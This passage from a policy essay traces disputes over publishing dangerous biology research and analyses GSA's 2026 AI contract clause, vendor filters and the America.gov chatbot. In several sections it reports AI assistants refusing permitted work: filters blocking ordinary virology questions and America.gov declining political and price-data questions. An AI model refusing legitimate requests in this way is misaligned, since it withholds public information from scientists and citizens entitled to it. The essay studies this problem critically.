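The sequence went into GenBank, where anyone can still download it. The inventors Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called this extremely foolish in the *New York Times*. The government chose to control the virus instead of the information. Within weeks, the CDC added the reconstructed virus to the list of pathogens that laboratories may hold only if they register and accept inspections.

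Earlier that year, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. Days before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was due to publish the paper, a senior HHS official, Stewart Simonson, asked the journal not to, arguing that the paper would guide terrorists. The Academy held the paper for about a month, met officials and then published it. Alberts, then the Academy's president, argued that the important facts were already easy to find online and that the analysis would help people protect the milk.

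Simonson regretted the decision. The Congressional Research Service quotes his complaint that if the Academy was wrong, HHS would have to deal with the consequences. This is a reasonable objection to letting a journal decide, and equally to letting an AI company decide.

The last dispute was over a gene sequence, a kind of record that an agency assistant might be asked to fetch. In 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't treat. After consulting federal officials, they left its gene sequence out of their papers and GenBank until a treatment was available, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed. Other scientists later released the sequence, and in 2015 CDC researchers reported that an existing antitoxin worked.

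Withholding the sequence was sensible given what the California scientists believed. But the sequence had strong similarities to known toxins, so outside experts might have corrected the mistake sooner if they had seen it.

### Who could order the withholding

| Dispute | Before or after publication | Legal power or request | Reasons public | Could anyone appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Before | Court order under nuclear secrecy law | Partly, since some court papers were secret | Yes, to a higher court |
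| 1918 virus, 2005 | Before | Request for a review | Yes, in outline | No formal route, and no need |
| Milk model, 2005 | Before, though reporters had advance copies | Request | Yes, once the letter became known | No, but the journal could refuse |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Before, though Fouchier had described the result | US request, then a Dutch export licence | Yes, apart from the security briefing | Not from the board, but the authors got a second hearing. The licence could go to court |
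| Botulinum gene, 2013 | Before | The authors' choice, after consulting officials | Yes | No |

Only two governments used legal power in these disputes. The American court order had the clearest legal basis but failed when the information appeared elsewhere. Dutch regulators approved the only paper they considered. In the other cases, American officials relied on scientists and editors to cooperate. The editors usually did so for a while and then published.

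The botulinum gene sequence was withheld the longest, and in that case one laboratory had found the strain and controlled the sequence. Withholding is much harder when a second group can reach the same result, as both Morland and the bird flu researchers showed. These cases support restricting new measurements that few places can produce, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, and count against trying to withdraw information already in circulation.

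All five disputes also arose before the papers were published. Once a paper was out, nobody asked librarians or professors to stop explaining it. The 1999 law that kept chemical-accident data off the internet is a closer precedent for that kind of restriction.

### US policy since the bird flu papers

After 2012, the government mostly tried to identify dangerous work before it started, instead of arguing about finished papers. A policy released the day before the board's reversal required agencies to review federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins if the work might have any of seven worrying effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. Epstein notes that the policy would have covered the bird flu experiments.

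In 2013, HHS added a framework that required H5N1 projects to meet seven criteria. One was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly, so HHS wasn't supposed to fund work whose results were too dangerous to share.

Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led the White House to pause funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. New review rules followed in 2017, and a combined policy replaced them in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered a stricter version.

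The result is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could seriously damage society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct agent, so the ban would probably cover a project like the 1918 reconstruction. An independent panel must review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

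The policy is much less strict about publication. Researchers must describe their precautions to a journal if it asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review for risky papers. The policy gives the government no new power to block a paper's publication. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy is "not intended to impede" researchers from conducting or publishing basic or applied research.

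Under the policy, research institutions, including government agencies that do life-science research, must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the security of such research. An official might cite this rule as a reason not to publish a dataset. But the policy works alongside existing statutes and can't create a FOIA exemption, so it doesn't fill the legal gap for hazardous biology. It also doesn't restrict what an institution explains about information it has already released.

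The White House's new high-risk life sciences policy still allows purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasted this monitoring with a funding ban. The policy has no rules for agencies or vendors on what an AI assistant may discuss.

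The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Their effect depends largely on how agencies apply them. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In September, research already flagged as potentially dangerous was still paused until NIH had its own requirements ready, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

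The NSABB has become much less active. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five voting members of a possible 25, and the last meeting it lists was in November 2024. The charter on the page, filed in April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless renewed. It estimated that supporting the board would take a fifth of one employee's time.

This is unfortunate because the board's latest assignment was closely related to the problem agencies face with AI assistants. Officials had asked it to recommend ways to reduce misuse of biological datasets and AI models, including safeguards on deployed models that would cause "minimal disruption to legitimate users". The page lists no report from that work.

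### What carries over to assistants

The bird flu dispute shows that withholding part of a result is reasonable only if the people who need the withheld part can get it. Officials asked for redactions before looking for a system to share the redacted details, and the plan failed. This is another reason for an agency to arrange trusted access for its virologists in advance.

Selective access has in some ways been easier for AI companies to build than it was for NIH in 2012, because FOIA doesn't cover a company's own files and a company can choose its trusted users by contract. That freedom also means a rejected applicant may have nobody to appeal to.

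The disputes also suggest that early judgements of danger are often wrong and need a date for review. The NSABB changed its mind within about four months when it saw better evidence, and the botulinum toxin turned out to be treatable. A vendor can correct a filter faster, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions after two months. But the bird flu researchers knew what the board objected to and could respond in person. When an AI refuses a scientist's question about an agency's dataset, the scientist often doesn't know why, so can't supply the fact that would change the decision.

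Past decisions to publish may also need review. The Congressional Research Service observed that even with the published methods, someone copying the bird flu work would need further technical knowledge and skill. The majority's view that the papers were not "immediately enabling" depended partly on what a reader could do with them. A capable AI assistant might supply some of the missing knowledge, so a board considering the same papers today could reasonably reach a different answer. That would be a reason to limit help with the experiments, but a much weaker reason to refuse to summarise papers that anyone can read.

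The biggest difference between those disputes and AI refusals is scale. The NSABB reviewed two complete papers, knew who had written them, and still split 12 to 6 on one. A filter has to classify each request almost immediately, mostly from its wording, and usually without information about who is asking. Having people review every request isn't realistic. CDC's staff chatbot alone has held more than 3 million chats, and reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

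People could review datasets and types of request instead. A panel could examine an agency's influenza collection once, decide that comparing two seasons is harmless, publish its reasons, and ask the vendor to allow those comparisons. Experts who disagreed could publish a dissent, as the six members did in 2012. The laboratory plan would be harder to review because the panel would have no finished document to examine. It would have to decide in advance which kinds of help were too dangerous, and the filter would still have to recognise them.

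## Whether the vendor or the government decides what the model refuses

A review panel might rule that an agency's assistant can safely compare two influenza seasons, but the vendor could keep blocking the comparison unless its contract said otherwise. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, proposed contract terms that would ban refusals based on a vendor's own policies, then softened its demands after industry complained. The clause it adopted, numbered 552.239-7001, should help agencies find out what a model refuses, but it is less clear whether it lets them change the refusals.

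### The "unbiased AI" guidance

The government's first rules on what its purchased models may say concerned politics rather than hazards. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Venable, describes these principles as requirements for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

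That December, OMB, the White House budget office, issued guidance on carrying out the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance set transparency, documentation and disclosure requirements for AI contractors and told agencies to revise their procurement policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

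CDC could learn from a vendor's acceptable use policy, before signing anything, that the vendor prohibits work on biological weapons. But CDC would have to test the vendor's filter to learn how often it misclassifies ordinary virology as weapons work.

The principles barely apply to safety refusals, because a refusal to plan a laboratory experiment contains no false or partisan claim. They matter more for subjects that an administration considers ideological, such as those covered on the pages CDC removed in 2025.

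### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

The argument over usage limits began with the military. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the administration ordered agencies, including HHS, to stop using Anthropic's products.

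The government's position has some force. Congress and the courts already decide what agencies may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making policy without a vote. But where there is little law, a rule that a model must help with anything lawful would require it to help with many things most people would want somebody to restrict. No statute, for example, required Anthropic to cut off the scientists it blocked in September.

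The limits Anthropic defended, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had nothing to do with biology or public data, yet health scientists lost Claude along with everyone else. Dropping the vendor is a crude remedy for refusals because the agency also loses the answers the model did give, at least until another vendor's model takes over.

Anthropic challenged the government in court and received mixed preliminary rulings. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the order to agencies. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. Neither ruling gave an agency a right to a model without usage limits.

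### The March draft

GSA published its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in early March, while the dispute was still recent. The draft required contractors to license their AI systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose", and Venable pointed out that Anthropic had objected to this kind of condition. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. The next sentence limited the ban so that nobody would have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

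Whether the ban would have helped someone with a question about influenza sequences depends on what caused the refusal:

- The vendor could switch off its filter without retraining anything, so the ban would probably have applied.
- A refusal that the model learned in training is part of its weights, so the vendor could have left it alone.
- A system prompt written by agency staff isn't the contractor's policy, so the agency could have kept whatever instructions it liked.

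In LatchBio's tests, OpenAI's filter caused about nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's refusals of legitimate tasks. The ban might have removed all of those refusals, or fewer if the model itself would have refused some of the requests that the filter blocked first. The ban would have changed very little for Grok 4.6, because its refusals came almost entirely from the model.

The exception for retraining also gave vendors who wanted to keep their biology limits an incentive to build them into the model instead of a filter, which would still comply with the ban. The ban might then have made refusals less visible without making them less common.

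Contractors had other complaints. Ward & Berry argued in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that the term "discretionary policies" was unclear and that safeguards trained into a model are hard to separate from the rest of it. A filter against biological weapons might look discretionary because no law requires it, but a vendor could reply that the filter protects the company from liability.

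Many government suppliers resell another company's model and can't change its safeguards. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision of the clause, although its only agreement with the provider was a click-through contract it couldn't negotiate. If the provider's filter blocked a veteran's doctor, the reseller would be in breach, and its only remedy would be to find another provider.

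The draft was more flexible than its critics usually acknowledged. Its last paragraph let the agency and the contractor jointly revise the section containing the ban when they placed an order. CDC could have bought a staff assistant with no vendor filter and a public one with the filter left on. But the agency would have had to ask for the filter, and an official with no background in biosecurity might not have known to ask.

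### Monitoring for misuse

GSA's drafts would also have made it harder for vendors to notice misuse. The March version restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June version went further. It would have required contractors to use automated processing "without human content review" and to keep audit logs that recorded activity without capturing the data itself.

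GSA had good reasons for this, since a company that reads an agency's questions can learn a lot about unpublished government work. But vendors' trusted access programmes depend partly on logs. A vendor that could neither filter a request nor review it afterwards would have to rely entirely on the agency to supervise its own staff.

The final clause is somewhat looser. It lets security, maintenance and technical support providers see government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop). A vendor could argue that investigating a suspected weapons project is part of running a secure service. It would be better to settle that question in the contract than during an investigation.

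### What changed in June

GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. It narrowed the government's licence from any lawful purpose to the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and limited it to the model's commercially available features.

Lawyers who studied the June draft disagreed about whether it still banned refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, wrote that the broad licence and the ban were both "gone". Letson and colleagues listed the ban and the exception for retraining among the provisions that were "largely unchanged".

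Even if the ban survived, the narrower licence would have weakened it. An agency that ordered a chatbot for explaining public statistics couldn't easily demand a laboratory plan from it. The vendor could also argue that a model with looser biology guardrails, which it offers only to vetted customers, isn't a commercially available feature. That argument seems weaker for a comparison of influenza sequences, which would clearly fall within the order if the agency had bought the assistant to explain its own data.

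Also in June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Claude models over concerns that their safeguards might be too weak. In the same few months, another part of the government had punished Anthropic for limiting its models too much.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the US government's use of a model, while the Commerce directive was about use by foreigners. A government can consistently want a powerful tool for its own staff and strong safeguards for everyone else. The vendors' trusted access programmes make a similar distinction between users.

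An agency's public assistant doesn't fit this division, because it belongs to the government but anyone can use it. A visitor to CDC's website might be a schoolteacher in Ohio or someone abroad whom the directive was meant to keep from using the model. If the March ban had applied to such an assistant and the agency hadn't asked for an exception, GSA could have required a vendor to remove the filter from a chatbot available worldwide. This is a good reason to write separate terms for staff and public assistants.

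### The clause in force since October

GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change it can make to its own purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA hasn't set a date for the rulemaking.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
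|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Chatbots, agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and government data is involved |
| Answering questions | No refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies | Lawyers disagree about whether the ban remained | "Reasonable efforts" to respond to factual questions |
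| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | Mostly removed, though vendors must supply related documents on request |
| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Shutdown costs the vendor may owe | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set in each contract | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |

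Will doesn't mention a ban on refusals in her summary of the final clause. The nearest provision she quotes requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The equivalent sentence in March required only that the model be truthful when responding.

An agency could read the new wording as a modest duty to answer. Comparing two seasons of influenza sequences is plainly factual analysis, and a vendor whose filter blocked that request week after week would struggle to call its efforts reasonable. But Will takes the sentence to mean that a model's answers should be factual, not that the model should always answer. GSA probably intended something closer to Will's reading, since the sentence goes on to list accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

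The clause also takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor therefore can't settle a dispute over a refusal just by citing its usage policy. It can still argue that blocking dangerous biology is consistent with reasonable efforts, and it would have the stronger case if the model had refused to provide a laboratory plan.

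Contractors must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. GSA seems to have been thinking mainly of guardrails that become too weak. A vendor that tightened a filter and began blocking CDC's influenza questions would have to report the change only if it counted as degraded performance, and the agency should insist that it does. Zava (2026) also notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after users do.

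The testing provisions are probably the most useful part of the clause for a science agency. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it, and choose what to measure. Before a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor.

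CDC could put 200 ordinary questions about its own datasets to both models. If the old one refused 4 and the new one refused 40, CDC would know before the switch, and could ask the vendor to adjust the filter or could prepare web pages that answered the blocked questions. But the right is limited when another company controls the model's retirement. In that case, Zava points out, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

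The clause requires a summary of certain steps that the system records, including its choice of model and its sources. When Anthropic's filter passes a question to a less capable model, the summary should show the switch even if the user never saw it. The clause covers only functions that the system already performs and records, so the summary might not reveal why a filter flagged a question.

When compliance with GSA's AI contract clause depends on how an agency configures the model, the contractor has to provide guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure it. An agency could use this requirement to ask which of its vendor's filters it can adjust. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes this as help with meeting the clause's requirements, which is narrower than a general right to change any guardrail.

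If testing shows that a model refuses too much and the vendor won't help, the agency can suspend it. The threat of suspension may be enough to change the vendor's mind when the model runs a staff assistant and an alternative is available. If a public assistant is built around one model, the agency would have to choose between accepting the excessive refusals and taking the assistant offline.

### What contractors and critics made of it

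Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies with major objections to the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Commenters often objected to the unbiased AI principles. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a non-profit association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that companies can answer only for what they control and can't guarantee that a model is neutral.

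The suppliers had a point, because a reseller can choose a model and write its system prompt but cannot inspect the training data for political slant. The same reasoning applies to refusals, and it suggests that agencies should hold the company that runs a filter responsible for it, rather than whoever signed the contract.

GSA gave way on much of this, removing most references to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*. She called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. A GSA spokesperson said the revised clause reflected the agency's work with industry and would be easier for companies to use.

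Civil liberties groups worried more about political pressure than about cost. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than the drafts had. But he thought an official could still use its language about accuracy and objectivity to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

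That risk is greatest at agencies whose data is politically awkward. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about contraception could call them ideological, test for them, and suspend the model until the vendor changed it. The vendor's independence would then give the public some protection.

The clause does much less about instructions that agency staff write themselves. The June draft barred only contractors from introducing partisan judgements through system prompts and other methods, and the final version dropped that language. If a CDC official told the agency's own assistant not to discuss hantavirus, outsiders would have to find the instruction and then challenge it under administrative law.

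### Whether the clause helps a member of the public

GSA wrote the clause to protect the government as a customer. The March draft's licence let "authorized Government personnel and contractors" use a system, and its definition of data inputs covered material submitted by or on behalf of the government. A schoolteacher who types a question into CDC's website is not in either authorized group and is not submitting the question on the government's behalf.

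The answer the teacher receives is different, because the March draft counted any content the system generated in performing the contract as government data, and the final clause applies to chatbots that produce such data. So the clause probably covers a public assistant that an agency buys through GSA, even though its users aren't parties to the contract.

Even with coverage, the teacher would have little recourse. The agency can run tests, demand documents and suspend the model, but a member of the public generally can't enforce a government contract made for the government's benefit. If the assistant refuses to compare two influenza seasons, the teacher can complain to the agency and hope it raises the problem with the vendor.

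Many current assistants may fall outside the clause. It applies to purchases under GSA contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to. OPM opened its personnel chatbot to the public 12 days before the clause took effect, so the chatbot's contract presumably predates the clause. The chatbots that CDC and NIH run for staff are older than OPM's.

An agency could fill some of this gap without waiting for GSA. It could test the public assistant as well as the staff one, and publish the refusal rates for questions about its own data. Staff who take over refused questions could report the refusals to the vendor. The March draft would have required contractors to give agencies a formal way to report problems and request changes, but complaints from the public would go through that channel only if the agency passed them along.

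## Which public body should write the rules, and by what procedure

Giving the government more control over an assistant's refusals doesn't guarantee that anyone will explain them. The clearest example is America.gov, a chatbot that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and GSA runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and draws on about 29,000 government websites for its answers.

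### America.gov's first two days

At first the chatbot answered from official sources even when they contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes an Associated Press test in which the chatbot replied that official sources did not show that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions, citing federal climate pages. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began declining "political questions", including whether he had been impeached.

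For a few hours on the day of its launch, the government's chatbot refused to discuss price data that the government publishes. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that in the morning the chatbot cited Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It refused the same question that afternoon and was answering such questions again by evening.

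The next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who won the 2020 election and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won (Lotz, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026). By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers too. The chatbot's answers about inflation still contradicted Trump that day, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

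The White House said only that it would keep updating America.gov to provide accurate information, and GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about guardrails. The headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House for the refusals, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, suggested some innocent causes to Lotz. A model may treat a borderline question as political on one attempt and not on the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site can reuse a saved answer for up to two hours. These causes could easily explain why two colleagues got different answers on the same morning. They explain less convincingly why refusals began on several subjects during the launch event. Those refusals look more like the result of a new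 instruction. If someone did add one, the public doesn't know who did, what the instruction was or why the answers resumed.

Other agencies could soon have the same problem. Trump's order gave OMB 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to connect their larger online services to America.gov, and OPM already plans to connect its personnel chatbot. Instructions written for the central chatbot could then determine what people are told about an agency's data, regardless of what the agency had decided.

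### The candidates

| Body | Legal authority | Technical knowledge | Speed | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency data and records officers | Good for their own agency's data | Strong on data and disclosure law, weak on hazards | Days or weeks, if they have the staff | Moderate |
| Agency scientists | Advisory | The best on their own data | Days | Moderate, though they may favour their own field |
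| OMB | Strong across the executive branch | Limited | Months | Weak against the president |
| Congress | The strongest | Limited | Usually years | Exposed to lobbying, but it acts in public |
| Courts | Can overturn rules but not write them | Limited | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | The strongest |
| Standing expert board | Advisory, unless Congress gives it more | Strong | Weeks per case | Depends on who can dismiss its members |

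An agency's chief data officer is a good person to sign the rules. The OPEN Government Data Act requires every agency to have one, and the job can't go to a political appointee. The officer also oversees the inventory where the agency records its restrictions on data. Records officers know the FOIA exemptions, but they are already overstretched. Baron and Wilczek (2026) describe scarce resources, backlogs, and electronic records growing in volume and complexity.

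Neither kind of officer is likely to know whether comparing two groups of viruses is dangerous. The agency's scientists would know, but they may have a professional interest in sharing or withholding their own data. They should advise on the rules and give their reasons in writing, but someone else should sign the rules.

OMB can bind every agency at once, and its memorandum M-25-21 already requires each agency to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. But OMB is part of the president's office, so it would be a poor judge of whether a chatbot may discuss grocery prices that embarrass the president.

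The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) "unbiased AI" guidance requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with refusing to give an official price index. However, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies the principles through contract terms for vendors, which would be little use if government staff wrote the instruction to refuse.

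Only Congress can create a new ground for withholding records, and it can act quickly to fill a narrow gap in the law. Less than ten months after the Supreme Court ruled against the Navy in *Milner*, Congress let the Defense Department withhold certain security information about critical infrastructure, including information on safeguarding explosives. The department must weigh the public interest and write down its reasons, which anyone can request. Congress could write a similar law for a small class of pathogen data. Congress would be much worse at listing the kinds of laboratory help an AI model should decline, because models change faster than statutes.

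Judges are the hardest to pressure, but they can act only when someone with standing sues, so they are better placed to hear a final appeal than to write rules.

A standing expert board could handle the hardest biology, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, but expertise alone wouldn't protect it from losing its members. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The federal biosecurity board has lost most of its members with less publicity. Commercial influence is also a risk, since some of the best-qualified people have consulted for AI companies. Congress could give members fixed terms and require them to disclose such work, although the Supreme Court has recently weakened legal limits on the president's power to dismiss officials.

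Dividing the work therefore makes more sense than giving it all to one body. Congress would define the grounds for withholding records, and OMB would set a common procedure. Each agency's chief data officer would issue the rules for its own data on the advice of its scientists, and the expert board would review only the rules that concern dangerous biology. The president could still pressure OMB and the agencies, so the public needs a way to see the rules and when they change.

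### Five steps from rule to review

No law requires an agency to follow the procedure below for an assistant's refusals, and nobody seems to have proposed all of it for that purpose. Most of its parts have precedents, however. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA covers the handling of a request from its arrival to an administrative appeal. In 2018 a group of academics and advocacy organisations proposed the Santa Clara Principles, under which social media companies would publish how many posts they remove, tell users why, and let them appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act has since made similar duties law for most online platforms.

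1. **The agency publishes its withholding rule.** The rule states what the assistant may decline, to whom and on what ground. A rule that keeps people from getting a record has to cite a FOIA exemption, while one that only limits help needs just a reason that a court wouldn't find arbitrary. FOIA already requires agencies to publish general policies and to post instructions to staff that affect the public. Whether instructions to a chatbot count is untested.

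2. **The assistant gives notice of each refusal.** The notice names the rule, links to the dataset, and tells the user whether the agency's instructions or the vendor's filter stopped the answer. FOIA requires reasons when an agency denies a formal request, but no law requires them for a question to a chatbot. OpenAI's rule on omissions that local law forces comes close. An agency's software could often produce the notice from the refusal code that a vendor's filter returns. It can't do this when a model quietly gives a vaguer answer, so the agency would have to look for those cases by testing.

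3. **The user can appeal to a person.** Current guidance mostly provides for complaints. OMB requires a way for users to give feedback on answers that violate its principles, but according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), a general inbox at the vendor is enough. Agencies' own policies must also include a way to report such answers, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes. Neither amounts to a right to a decision. M-25-21 does require human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for "high-impact" AI, but a chatbot that explains influenza tables probably isn't in that category. Even for systems that are, agencies can grant waivers, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A better rule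 would promise a decision from a named office within FOIA's usual 20 working days, and much sooner during an outbreak.

4. **The agency keeps a public log.** It would count refusals by dataset, rule and cause, and give the date of every change to the system prompt and the office that made it. HHS's *Section I*, part of the department's yearly report on FOIA, appears on a website that also offers logs of FOIA requests, so the idea isn't foreign to CDC's parent department. The refusal log should leave out the questions themselves, since people may type in details of their health. OPM already reviews its chatbot's unanswered questions and, as FedScoop reported, checks whether the error messages are useful. Publishing the counts would be a small further step.

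5. **The agency reviews the rule on a fixed date.** The biosecurity board reversed itself on bird flu within about four months, so a restriction should expire after perhaps a year unless someone renews it with fresh reasons. OMB's own guidance on unbiased AI expires in December 2027. Before each review, the agency would test how often the assistant refuses permitted questions, which the GSA clause lets it do for the systems that the clause covers. It wouldn't need the model's weights, which OMB tells agencies not to demand. If the agency bought through a reseller, it might get little help from the developer. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes OMB's warning that this depends on the developer's willingness to collaborate.

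The fourth step would have helped most with America.gov. A dated entry showing which office told the chatbot to avoid political questions, and that it later withdrew the instruction, would have answered most of what reporters wanted to know. If there had been no entry, people would have had more reason to believe Nesting's innocent explanations.

Handling appeals need not take much staff time for an assistant with modest traffic. Suppose it receives 10,000 questions a week, refuses 1 percent of them, and one in 20 of the refused users appeals. At half an hour each, the five appeals would take two and a half hours. A chatbot for the whole federal government would need far more staff time, and it should send appeals about an agency's data to that agency.

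### Requests for a chatbot's system prompt

A system prompt that an agency wrote and stored is ordinarily an agency record, so people can request it without a new procedure. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* counted more than 100 FOIA requests about government AI, including one from a *New York Times* reporter to the Treasury for transcripts of an employee's chats with AI systems. No request for a federal chatbot's system prompt seems to have attracted public attention so far.

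Someone who wanted the prompt for America.gov could ask GSA for the version in force on a given date. GSA might withhold parts that reveal a vendor's confidential information, but it would have more trouble claiming that an instruction already in use was part of an internal deliberation. If GSA released the prompt and at least three people had requested it, FOIA would require the agency to post it online.

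If only the National Design Studio held the prompt, the requester might not be able to get it through FOIA, which doesn't cover White House offices whose sole function is to advise the president. The studio builds websites, so the government might lose if it claimed this exception, but the dispute could take a long time. This is a good reason for the agency that runs a chatbot to keep its own copy of the instructions.

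FOIA is also slow compared with a chatbot that changes several times in two days. In August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) requested records from White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. Ten days later that office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the group eventually filed a motion in court.

British experience suggests that narrow requests are more likely to succeed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at first resisted a request for the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, arguing that they mixed personal and official use. It released them once the request covered only official use, according to the consultancy SEC Newgate. But it refused requests for the chatbot records of its staff (DSIT, *FOI2025-00257*, 2025) and of ministers (DSIT,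 *FOI2025-00262*, 2025). A request for a system prompt would be much narrower than one for everyone's conversations, although these cases don't show how the department would treat it.

British government departments have to publish transparency records for algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public. The record for GOV.UK Chat discloses some of the tool's rules without anyone having to request them, even the one about 16-digit numbers. Users can use it to find out why a question failed, though it doesn't log refusals or offer an appeal.

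Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer chatbot, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. So publishing the government's instructions to Grok would be much less radical than it sounds.

### The procedure applied to influenza sequences

Suppose that CDC writes a withholding rule for its public assistant and its collection of influenza sequences. Its virologists advise, the chief data officer signs, and the agency invites comments. The rule might have three parts:

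- The assistant will always fetch or link to a published record.
- It will summarise the records and compare seasons.
- It will not write laboratory plans for changing how a virus behaves.

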